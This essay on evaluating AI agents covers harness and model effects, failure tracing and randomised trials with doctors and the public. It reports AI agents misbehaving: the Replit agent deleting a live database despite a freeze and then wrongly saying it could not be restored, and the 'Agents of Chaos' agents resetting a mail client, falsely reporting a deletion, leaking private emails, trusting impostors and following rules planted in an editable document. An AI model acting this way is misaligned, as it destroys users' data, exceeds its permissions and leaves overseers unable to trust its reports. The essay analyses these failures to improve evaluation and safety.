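By the same calculation, the variance due to the harness in the three-by-three table is 150.1 / 9, or 16.7. Individual attempts succeeded 58% of the time, so their variance is about 2,430, and the harness accounts for 0.7% of it. The same harness effect is therefore 88% of one total and 0.7% of another, although in both cases moving from the minimal to the full harness adds 10 points on average. Studies should report the change in points, because readers can't interpret a percentage of variance without knowing what the total includes.

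Averages can also hide opposite effects. One of Gringras's benchmarks measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. In a "map-reduce" harness, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, the models' average score rose by 0.4 points. But Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 rose by 18.8, so the average would badly mislead a company that used Opus.

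Map-reduce also changed the test. The questions were multiple choice, but when the harness passed parts of a question to the model, it usually left out the answer options until the final step. In a separate experiment, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions, and scores on most of the benchmarks differed by about 5 to 20 points. Some of the apparent change in safety may therefore come from the question format. Gringras's advice to test every configuration separately is right either way, but evaluators should also check that the harness passes on the whole question.

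Public leaderboards add another problem, because companies often submit a new model together with a new harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed two leaderboards with a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each model and harness, allowing for task difficulty. Across all the SWE-bench Verified runs, harnesses seemed to account for 38% of the variation. But in most of those runs, neither the model nor the harness appeared in any other run, so no statistical method could reliably separate their effects. The retailer created the same problem when it installed a new model and turned on write access in the same week.

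The paper concludes that on both leaderboards the model mattered far more than the harness. This doesn't contradict the three-by-three experiment, because leaderboards usually include both weak and strong models, like the version with the invented fourth model. Broken runs can also distort such results. Including runs that scored zero increased the estimated variation between particular model-harness pairings more than fivefold.

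A buyer can't assume that a better model will make the choice of harness unimportant. Stronger models may need less help, and Epoch AI says that harnesses have an especially large effect on weaker models. The GAIA study preregistered a similar prediction, but it failed. On the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from the elaborate harnesses. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses when a score of 0.8 counted as a pass (a correlation of −0.73), but not when only full marks did (+0.16).

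### Finishing a task and getting it right

A low score can mean that the agent gave wrong answers or that it never delivered an answer at all. Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory separate the two with a valid completion rate:

Valid completion rate = runs that end normally with a scorable result / all runs

A completion can be valid even if its result is wrong. If the retailer's agent ended all 300 conversations properly but refused every refund, its valid completion rate would be 100%.

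The measure is useful because the two kinds of success can point in opposite directions. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that lasts several simulated days, the team tested Kimi K2.7 in four harnesses:

| Harness | Valid completion rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 12.0 |
| Pi CLI | 99.3% | 11.9 |
| OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 |

Someone who monitored only crashes and time-outs would choose Codex CLI, in which Kimi did almost none of the work. DeepAgents scored a respectable 58.7 points although nearly half its runs broke down, because an agent can finish part of a task before that happens. Those runs contributed 17.4 of the points. Whether this partial work has any value depends on the deployment, since a half-updated customer record may be worse than an untouched one.

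In 40.5% of the Pi runs and 6.8% of the Codex runs, Kimi's reasoning mentioned an action it was about to take, but the model then produced neither the action nor any text. This can't be the main reason for the two low scores, because the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others in the same harness.

A model's valid completion rate can be steady across harnesses while its success rate varies widely. DeepSeek V4 Flash's valid completion rate, averaged over four benchmarks, was between 91% and 94% in all four harnesses. But its success rate on one of those benchmarks, a test of planning with very long documents, ranged from 21% to 51%.

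The team combines the two measures by counting a run's score only if the run ended validly, then dividing the average by the model's best result in any harness. They call the result Fit. A Fit of 80 means that the model achieved 80% of its best observed score, averaged over the benchmarks. Fit helps someone who has already chosen a model, but it can't show which model is better, because it compares each model only with its own best results.

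Averaging over benchmarks can hide interactions in completion rates as well. Kimi's completion rate in Codex CLI was 17.6 percentage points lower than expected from the model and harness averages on programming tasks, but 14.4 points higher on long-document tasks. Over all six benchmarks, the interaction was 0.1 points, so the pairing would seem unremarkable.

### Harnesses that leave little to the model

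A factorial design can still mislead if one of the harnesses does most of the task itself. ComtradeBench's original harness is an extreme case. It retried, removed duplicates and submitted the file itself, and every model got the same score in it. If that harness were one column of a table, the model effect would look small whatever the scores in the other columns.

Suppose two models both score 95% in a harness that handles most of the task, and score 80% and 40% in a bare harness. The average difference is 20 points, but the actual difference is 0 in the first harness and 40 in the bare one. A company that uses the first harness should buy the cheaper model, while a researcher who wants to know which model can cope without help should look only at the bare-harness scores.

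An evaluator can check whether the harness accounts for most of a score by replacing the model with a simple script. If the script does nearly as well as the leading models, as happened on ComtradeBench, the scores are weak evidence of those models' capability.

Leaving a decision to the model isn't always enough to tell models apart. Zhang and colleagues, who audited ComtradeBench, also tried a harness that handled everything except the choice to retry or skip after an error. In 120 runs, no model ever chose to skip, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

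A harness that gives more help can also widen the gap between models. In the three-by-three table, the best and worst models are 3 points apart in the minimal harness, 2.5 in the improved one and 5 in the full one. The full harness checks each step and reports problems to the model, and some models may make better use of those reports than others.

Sometimes a harness contains answers to the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found from their logs, after paying for the runs, that a customer-service harness supplied with the benchmark included real test questions among its examples. They dropped the harness from their analysis. In a factorial table, the leaked questions would have made it look very good.

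### Neutral harnesses and commercial products

An evaluator can compare models in a neutral harness, which treats every model the same way, or in the products that AI companies build around their own models. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 models in a neutral harness. It argues that a score from a commercial product reflects the company's engineering as well as its model, and that nobody can reproduce the score after the product changes. The *Claw-Eval* harness has no prompts or retry rules written for a particular model, and anyone can inspect its code.

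They also checked whether the harness favoured Claude, since Claude Code was one of the products that inspired it. The harness rejected 3.3% of all tool calls as badly formed, and 2.1% of those from Claude Opus 4.6. Four models from other companies had lower rejection rates than Opus, and no company's models led on every measure. These checks make it unlikely that the harness gives Claude an advantage in formatting tool calls. They don't show that it suits every model equally well, because a model can format its tool calls correctly and still work badly with the harness's prompts or its handling of long histories.

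Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products to find out what the best current systems can do. It warns that customising the harness for each model makes direct comparison difficult and may fit the harness to the test. The advice is sound as long as nobody uses scores from one kind of test to answer the question the other is meant for.

A model's score in its maker's own product also isn't necessarily the highest it can reach. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it on Terminal-Bench, and GPT never got its highest score in Codex. METR's comparison supports the same conclusion.

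A company that uses several models may prefer to maintain one harness for all of them. The Shanghai team tested how far a shared harness might fall behind the best one for each model. They chose a harness using the results of two models and checked it on a third, repeating this so that each model was the third once. They chose OpenCode every time. It was the best harness for two of the models and 2.7 Fit points behind the best for the other. This is encouraging, but three models from one experiment are weak evidence of how well OpenCode would suit the next model released.

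Running every model in every harness becomes expensive as their numbers grow. *Model or Scaffold?* suggests running each new model in one reference harness and each new harness with a few strong models. With 20 models and 10 harnesses, a full factorial design has 200 combinations. Running all 20 models in the reference harness and three of them in each of the other nine takes only 47. This is enough to estimate the average effects of the models and harnesses, but it leaves most interactions between them unmeasured.

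The paper therefore advises users to test a model in the harness they will deploy. The retailer would use public results to choose two or three models, then run them in its own support software on old refund requests. If the supplier also sells a complete support product, the retailer should test that as a separate option, with the same requests and access to the order system.

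## Tracing a failure in the field to its cause

Suppose the retailer picks a model and a harness based on those tests, and three weeks after launch the agent pays a £340 refund to the wrong customer. The retailer now has to work backwards to the cause from a single failure, in a situation nobody designed. The transcript is a poor guide because the last step before the loss was a tool call that the model produced, whichever part went wrong. The model will therefore appear to be at fault almost every time.

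### Permissions and the chance of harm

A harmful action does lasting damage only if the model attempts it, the system allows it and nobody reverses it:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(allowed, given an attempt) × P(not reversed, given that it was allowed)

Suppose two retailers use the same model for 10,000 refund requests each, and it attempts 200 wrong refunds at both. The first retailer's agent can pay any refund, and an accountant checks the payments once a month. At the second, a supervisor must approve each refund, and the money leaves a day later so that staff can still cancel it.

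| | First retailer | Second retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds attempted | 200 (2% of requests) | 200 (2% of requests) |
| Wrong refunds allowed | 200 (100% of attempts) | 20 (10% of attempts) |
| Wrong refunds never reversed | 100 (50% of those allowed) | 5 (25% of those allowed) |

Lasting harm follows 1% of requests at the first retailer and 0.05% at the second, a twentyfold difference with the same model. The attempt rates are equal, but this is visible only if both retailers log the attempts that the system blocked as well as the payments it made. Anyone who compared only the losses would wrongly conclude that the second retailer had bought a much better model.

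But the attempt rate may change when permissions change. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had no tool for deleting an email. When someone pressed it to delete one, it reset its owner's whole mail client instead. If the second retailer's limits led its agent to attempt twice as many wrong refunds by other routes, and the controls caught the same share of them, the difference between the retailers would be tenfold.

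### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building with it. SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded, says the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Such text can make a model less likely to attempt a change, but it doesn't stop the system from carrying it out. SaaStr says Replit's design had no way to enforce a freeze. The app also used one database for both development and live data, so the agent's commands reached the real records.

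The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a post quoted by The Stack that backups allowed a one-click restore. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That explains why it lacked the right answer, but a more careful model with the same access could have said that it didn't know instead of giving a wrong answer.

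Replit soon announced separate databases for development and live use, a better restore function, access to the documentation, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. With separate databases, the same commands would have gone to the development database and left the live records alone. No experiment is needed to conclude this, but it doesn't show how often the model would issue such commands, or whether another model would have respected the freeze. NDTV reported that Masad also promised a post-mortem to establish exactly what had happened. Replit could reasonably start on the safeguards before it had that explanation.

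### Memory and integration

The table lists six kinds of fault in memory and integration, with the record that would expose each.

| Fault | What the user sees | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Stale memory | The agent applies last year's policy | The date of the stored note |
| Missing memory | It repeats questions or work | The exact text the harness sent to the model |
| Corrupted memory | It states a wrong fact with confidence | The history of changes to the note |
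| Missing data | It guesses, or says it can't help | The documents the search returned |
| Wrong identity information | It does the right thing for the wrong person | The identifier passed to the tool |
| Misreported tool result | It announces something that never happened | The outside system itself |

In *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics*, Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026) found memory faults in an agent that checks sound recordings for measurement errors. In its best configuration, the agent scored perfectly in almost every run. In one of the exceptions, it lost its saved results and reported that all the recordings were faulty. In another, it submitted material left in its workspace from an abandoned attempt. Someone who read only these answers would probably have concluded that the model was bad at analysing sound.

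They also deliberately put a false table of thresholds in the agent's memory and left the correct one in a separate file. The agent needed these thresholds to decide what counts as a fault. When the instructions mentioned both sources equally, the agent used only the correct table in 25 of 30 runs, only the false one in 4, and both in 1. When the instructions named the correct file first, it used the correct table in all 30 runs. The drop from four runs using only the false table to none could still be chance. If the wording had no effect, a split that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

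Raising the model's reasoning effort led the agent to consult both tables more often, in 11 of 30 runs, but didn't clearly improve its scores. An operator who responded to the bad answers by paying for more reasoning would have left the false table in place.

Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, had a similar fault in 2026. It normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has access to its reasons for each change. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce computing costs by clearing old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the software keep clearing it on every later turn. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, which could be mistaken for signs of a worse model.

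False claims about tool results need particular care because the model may have misreported a result or accurately relayed one that turned out to be wrong. Suppose the retailer's agent tells a customer that her refund has gone through, and it hasn't. If the payment service returned an error, the model misreported it, as in the read-only office tests by Sadon and colleagues. If the service returned "accepted" and the bank rejected the payment an hour later, the model passed on what it had received. To tell which happened, the investigator has to compare the service's raw reply, the version the harness showed the model, and the bank record.

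### Replaying the failure

Reading the logs can suggest a cause, and an experiment can test it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Preserve the logs before anyone restarts or repairs the system. Keep the messages, tool calls, raw replies and blocked actions, along with a copy of the memory and the configuration record.
2. Rebuild the state in an isolated copy, including the database as it stood at the time, so that no replay can pay a real refund.
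3. Replay the case many times with nothing changed, to find out how often it fails.
4. Swap the model and keep the configuration fixed.
5. Put the original model back and change one component at a time.
6. Compare the failure rates.

In the case of the £340 refund, suppose the agent's memory contains a note that confuses two customers called J. Patel, and the refund tool accepts a name without a customer number. The retailer replays the case 100 times under each of four conditions:

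| Condition | Wrong refunds in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 30 |
| Different model | 24 |
| Note corrected | 2 |
| Tool requires a customer number | 0 |

Correcting the note lowers the failure rate by 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 19 to 37. Swapping the model lowers it by 6 points, but the interval runs from an 18-point drop to a 6-point rise, so the retailer can't tell whether the other model is better in this situation. The note and the tool are both causes, since changing either one prevents nearly all the failures. If the other model had asked for a customer number every time, the model would have been a third cause.

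Some failures occur only when a particular model is combined with a particular harness. *When Agents Fail*, by Zhang and colleagues, cites a study of software issues in which certain failures depended on both the model's behaviour and how the harness read its output or managed its context. Swapping either the model or the harness would make such a failure disappear, so an investigator who tried only one swap would blame only the part they had changed. The crossed design used to compare models and harnesses also works for investigating a single incident.

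The number of replays needed depends on how rare the failure is. If it occurs once in 1,000 runs, 50 replays will probably show nothing, and the retailer would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Starting each replay just before the wrong step saves time, because the run has already reached the dangerous situation. The failure rate in these replays will usually be higher than in everyday use, so the retailer can use it to compare causes but not to predict losses.

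### One component at a time

Hildenbrand and colleagues applied steps four and five to a whole task. Their 50 artificial recordings imitated the sound inside an electric car, half clean and half containing known faults. In the hardest task, the agent had to name every fault and say when it occurred. It started with no specialised tools. The researchers then added 13 analysis programs, instructions for using them, and finally the file of correct thresholds. They ran every configuration ten times with each of two models, GPT 5.6 terra and the weaker GPT 5.6 luna. The table gives average scores on the hardest task, where 1 means the agent found every fault and reported no false ones.

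| Configuration | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No specialised tools | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Tools | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Tools and instructions | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Tools, instructions and thresholds | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Suppose a company was using the stronger model, terra, with tools and instructions, and was unhappy with its score of 0.69. Adding one file would have raised the score to 1.00. The weaker model, luna, averaged 0.80 with that file, which is at least as good as terra without it, given the variation between runs. The model still mattered, since terra scored higher than luna in every row.

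Four configurations can't establish the paper's conclusion that a weak model sets a limit no harness design can overcome. The paper also concludes that instructions changed how the agent worked without changing its accuracy. This is roughly right for terra, which ran all nine fault detectors in 71 of 80 runs with the instructions and in none without them, while its scores rose on some tasks and fell on others. But with the instructions, luna's score on the hardest task rose from 0.26 to 0.54, far more than the variation between runs would explain. An investigator should therefore test a component with the model that failed, even if published results suggest that the component makes no difference.

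When a test removes a component, the agent must also have no other way to use it. In one run meant to exclude specialised tools, the agent found leftover copies of the programs on the disk and used them, although the log recorded no such calls.

### What a replay can't recover

Some causes are on the provider's servers, where a customer can't record or reproduce them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults from August and September 2025 that made Claude's answers worse without any change to the trained models. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users got a series of bad answers while others noticed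 nothing.

Suppose a customer had resent the prompt behind one of those bad answers 100 times while the rate was 0.8%. Even if every request had gone to a server at random, there would have been a 45% chance that none reached a faulty one. The customer would then have wrongly concluded that the failure was a fluke.

Another fault sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options. It appeared or disappeared depending on what else the server had been computing and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and undid the change there as a precaution. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

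Customers could have sent the same request through different providers and compared the results. Two of the faults didn't affect other companies' platforms, and the misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's. If a request fails through one provider but repeatedly succeeds through another that serves the same version, the weights are probably not the cause.

In the 2026 case, the useful comparison was between Claude Code and direct access to the model, which Anthropic says was unaffected. Besides introducing the reasoning bug, the company had lowered the default reasoning effort and later added an instruction to keep replies short. At first, its own tests didn't reproduce the problems users reported. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public, and the tests were too narrow to detect the small loss of quality from the new instruction.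 Two unrelated experiments also hid the reasoning bug from staff. Anthropic found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

These accounts come from the company that made the mistakes, and a company that sells models would rather find the fault in its software than in a model. Outsiders can check the symptoms more easily than the cause. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had started doing less research before editing code. InfoQ says the symptoms she reported closely fit Anthropic's explanation, though the company's account doesn't confirm everything in her report. She could tell from her logs that the agent's behaviour had changed, but not why, because either a lower effort setting or a worse model could produce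 that pattern.

A replay also takes place without the people in the original conversation. The retailer can resend the first message, but if the agent answers differently this time, someone has to guess what the customer would have written next.

### Six agents with almost unlimited access

*Agents of Chaos* contains some of the most detailed published examples of failures in agents with broad access. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents running in a live laboratory system. All six used OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

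Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, memory that lasted between sessions, and access to email and Discord. It could run any command on its machine, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite its own instructions. Shapira and colleagues point out that this setup went beyond OpenClaw's default settings and against its security advice that the agents aren't meant for several users and that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to them.

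The table sorts the paper's eleven main cases by the part that a different configuration would most likely have changed. This sorting is a prediction, because Shapira and colleagues didn't rerun the cases in other configurations.

| Part | Case | What happened | What would probably have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 1 | Ash reset its owner's mail client to remove one email | A delete tool, and no right to reset the client |
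| Permissions | 2 | Agents ran commands and retrieved emails for people who didn't own them | Separate rights for owners and others |
| Permissions | 3 | Jarvis disclosed emails containing bank and medical details | No access to the owner's mail for others |
| Permissions | 7 | Ash deleted parts of its memory and stopped serving other users | Owner's approval for such changes |
| Run limits | 4 | Two agents exchanged messages for about an hour, and background programs had no end point | Limits on time and number of turns |
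| Run limits | 5 | Memory files kept growing, and ten large attachments overloaded the mail server | Storage limits |
| Memory | 10 | Ash followed rules in a linked document that an outsider could edit | Rules that only the owner can edit |
| Integration | 8 | Ash accepted a display name as proof of ownership, then erased its own files | A check of the permanent user ID |
| Integration | 11 | Ash sent accusations about a named person to its contacts for an impostor | The same check, and approval for mass emails |
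| Provider | 6 | Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects broke off with an error | A different provider or model |
| None | 9 | Doug taught Mira to download research papers | Nothing went wrong |

In case 1, the agent reported that it had deleted the email, but its owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website because the reset had affected only the local software. Better permissions would have protected the mail client, but the agent might still have made the false report.

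Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that such vulnerabilities exist in realistic conditions, which takes one example of each, and they say they weren't estimating failure rates. They divide the causes into contingent ones, which better engineering could probably fix, and fundamental ones. Their main example of a fundamental cause is that a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from instructions inside a document. They warn that making agents more capable without solving such problems could make them less safe.

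The limited conclusion is sound. The division into contingent and fundamental causes is plausible but untested, because the study had no comparison group of runs that differed in one known respect. The results also can't show which model is safer. Agents running Kimi appear in nine of the ten failures and agents running Claude in two, but the two groups had different owners and worked on different Discord servers, and the researchers chose which agents to attack. One agent, Ash, appears in seven cases. According to the paper, the researchers also didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate for either model.

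Two episodes come closer to a comparison. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. Both ran on the same Claude model, so the difference must come from their memories, their instructions, the details of the two conversations or chance. In case 8, Ash rejected the false owner in a channel where it could see the earlier conversation, but accepted the same name in a new channel where it couldn't. This suggests the missing history mattered, but it happened once, after several other researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed.

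A follow-up could run both models in two configurations, the one from the study and one that follows OpenClaw's security advice. With 20 attempts at each of the ten failures, that would take 800 runs. Case 6 needs a different test. Kimi's weights are public, so someone could run them on another company's servers and see whether the errors disappear. Shapira and colleagues mention in passing that when their agents got stuck during setup, they brought in Claude Code or Cursor's coding agent, which usually did better. This hints that the harness mattered, but those products may also have used different models.

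### Should a good model be safe in any configuration?

Some people will object that a good model wouldn't delete a live database whatever access it had, and that blaming the configuration excuses the model's developer too easily. This is partly right. Jarvis could edit stored emails directly, but declined when a researcher asked it to. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email. Broad access doesn't make harm inevitable, and a model that attempts fewer harmful actions protects every customer, including those who never read the security advice.

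But some situations leave even an excellent model without a safe and useful choice. In case 7, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would stop replying, but the harness called it again with each new message. Shapira and colleagues say that even a perfectly calibrated agent would fail there without a way to opt out. A model that receives only a display name can't find out who is typing. It could refuse everyone, but then it would be useless to its owner.

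The two retailers show how much each remedy can achieve. If the first retailer switched to a model that attempted half as many wrong refunds, its lasting losses would fall from 100 to 50. If it kept the old model and copied the second retailer's controls, they would fall to 5. With both changes, it could expect two or three. A developer who says a model is safe even when badly configured is making a claim about its worst case, and should list the bad configurations it has tested.

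### Cause and responsibility

A replay can show that a change would have prevented a failure, but not who should have made it. For case 1, Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for blame: the person who asked for the deletion, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the harness, and the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, and use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions.

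The two questions can have different answers. In the Replit case, the shared database was a cause of the loss. Lemkin half blamed himself for not realising that the app had only one, while Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Masad's view seems fairer, because Replit designed the arrangement and sold it to people who might not be programmers. That judgement depends on what each side knew and could control, which replays would not reveal.

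Failure rates don't determine shares of the blame either. In the case of the £340 refund, correcting the note prevented 28 of the 30 failures and requiring a customer number prevented all 30, but that doesn't mean whoever built the refund tool owes slightly more than whoever built the memory. The supplier may have warned the retailer to require customer numbers, or the retailer may have asked for that check and never received it. Their contract and emails will help settle who pays. Meanwhile, the retailer can correct the note and change the tool.

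## Running randomised trials with people who use AI

A replay doesn't include the person who typed the request, and many AI tools are useful only if somebody reads the answer and acts on it. To find out whether such a tool helps, an evaluator has to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare their work.

### What random access measures

Suppose a law firm randomly chooses half of its 200 solicitors to receive an AI assistant for reviewing contracts. The assistant comes with a new document viewer, a two-hour course and a rule that a second solicitor checks every review. After a month, the solicitors with the assistant catch 80% of the problem clauses that the firm planted in test contracts, and the others catch 70%.

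Those 10 points are the effect of a package that includes the model, the viewer, the course and the rule. They also depend on the other solicitors having the firm's ordinary search tools. If those solicitors had used a rival AI assistant instead, the same package might have gained 3 points.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, includes a template sentence for reporting a trial's results. The evaluator fills in the population and task, the kind of access people were assigned, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond what the trial tested.

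To divide up the 10 points, the firm would need more groups, which trial designers call arms.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Plain chat window against ordinary tools | Ordinary access to the model |
| Full package against plain chat window | The viewer, course and second check, for people who have the model |
| Full package against the same package without AI | The model, for people who have everything else |
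| Full package with a newer model against the current one | Replacing the model |
| Model alone against full package | What changes when people are involved |

The package without AI is easy to forget, but a second solicitor would catch some missed clauses with no AI at all.

A trial can measure the effects of the model and the package with the same participants by testing every combination of the two. The firm could put 50 solicitors in each of four groups, giving each group either the old or the new model, with either a plain chat window or the full package. It would then compare the 100 people who had the new model with the 100 who had the old one, and use the same 200 people to compare the package with plain chat. Testing whether the package's effect depends on the model takes more people. This interaction is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is twice that of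 a main effect, so detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes four times as many people.

### Two trials of doctors using GPT-4

The two medical trials that Lin cites each had some of these arms, but not the same ones. GPT-4 helped doctors very little in the first trial and quite a lot in the second. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 American doctors in November and December 2023. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and a random half also got ChatGPT Plus running GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the chatbot.

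The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The doctors used the tool in all 22 cases where transcripts survived. But they had no training in writing prompts, and 7 of the 25 with access had previously used such a tool once or never. GPT-4 alone scored much higher with a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts.

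Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave the same six cases to 70 other doctors in December 2024 and January 2025. They wrote instructions that made GPT-4 act as a diagnostic partner, without retraining it. In one arm, doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could then revise. The system also produced a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses, with a critique of each.

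| Condition | 2023 trial (medians) | 2024–25 trial (means) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with ordinary ChatGPT | 76% | Not tested |
| Doctors with the AI's opinion first | Not tested | 85% |
| Doctors with the AI's opinion second | Not tested | 82% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% |

### Was it the workflow?

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to tailoring the AI for collaboration rather than to a better model. In their 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, they referred only to the potential gains from tailoring when models are comparable. The data didn't change between the two versions, and the preprint's more cautious wording fits them better.

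Both papers call the model GPT-4, a name that covers several versions, and Everett and colleagues acknowledge that updates between the trials may have had an effect. Their main evidence that the model was equally good is that GPT-4 alone had similar median scores, 92% and 89.5%. But with only six cases, this comparison could easily miss a real difference between two versions of GPT-4. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) tested o1-preview, a later OpenAI model, on the same cases. After adjustment, o1-preview scored 4.4 points higher than GPT-4, with an interval from 19 points lower to 28 points higher.

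The instructions were certainly different. Doctors in the first trial wrote their own prompts. In the second, a facilitator began each session by showing them how to paste in the whole case. That demonstration might explain much of the gain by itself, since GPT-4 alone also worked from the whole case. The doctors had more experience too, with 39% using generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first trial. (The second paper says that 32% of the first trial's doctors were first-time users, but the first trial's own table puts those who had never used such a tool at 16%.)

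The second trial also had no separate control group. Its 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI's opinion second. Comparing those answers with the AI-first group's is reasonable because the doctors were randomly assigned, although those who knew help was coming may have tried less hard at first. The improvement from 75% to 82% is weaker evidence because it compares the same doctors before and after they saw the AI's opinion, so it includes any gain from looking at the case again.

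Even if the trials were otherwise identical, the difference between their results would be uncertain. The gain was 9.9 points with the AI-first workflow and 2 points with ordinary access, a difference of 7.9. Combining the published intervals gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 16 points for that difference. For the AI-second workflow, the difference from ordinary access is 4.8 points, with an interval from about −2 to 11. A significant gain in one trial and an insignificant gain in the other don't show that the gains differ significantly.

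Ordinary access to GPT-4 has also helped doctors with decisions about patient care. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomly assigned 92 doctors to make these decisions with or without GPT-4 in ChatGPT Plus. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper that summarises this research, the doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. The small effect in the first diagnostic trial may therefore have been partly due to the task.

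A hospital can reasonably conclude that the tailored system helped doctors with these written cases compared with conventional resources, but not that replacing ordinary ChatGPT with it would add 8 points. Measuring that difference would take a trial in which doctors used the same model version over the same period, some with plain chat, some with plain chat and the pasting demonstration, and some with the full workflow.

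The workflow may also have changed what the model contributed. The AI's instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, this initial analysis included all of a doctor's three diagnoses for the case 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A model that repeats the doctor's ideas is less useful as a second opinion, even if it scores well alone.

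Newer models haven't removed the gap between AI alone and doctors with AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases unaided and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The 20-point gain isn't directly comparable with the 2-point gain from 2023, partly because the unaided clinicians in the nephrology trial had no other reference material.

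### When the user isn't a doctor

The gap can be much wider for people without medical training. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three quarters, chosen at random, used one of three models from 2024, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

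The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions. This let them see where the information went missing.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
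| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Much of the first drop seems to come from what people typed. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

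Participants then had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups didn't differ significantly in their answers about what to do next.

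Command R+ was the weakest model when tested alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. That reversal could be chance, but it is a reason not to choose a model for the public only by that score. Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did with the models. Models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about conditions where people using them scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, but these did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to real people's results.

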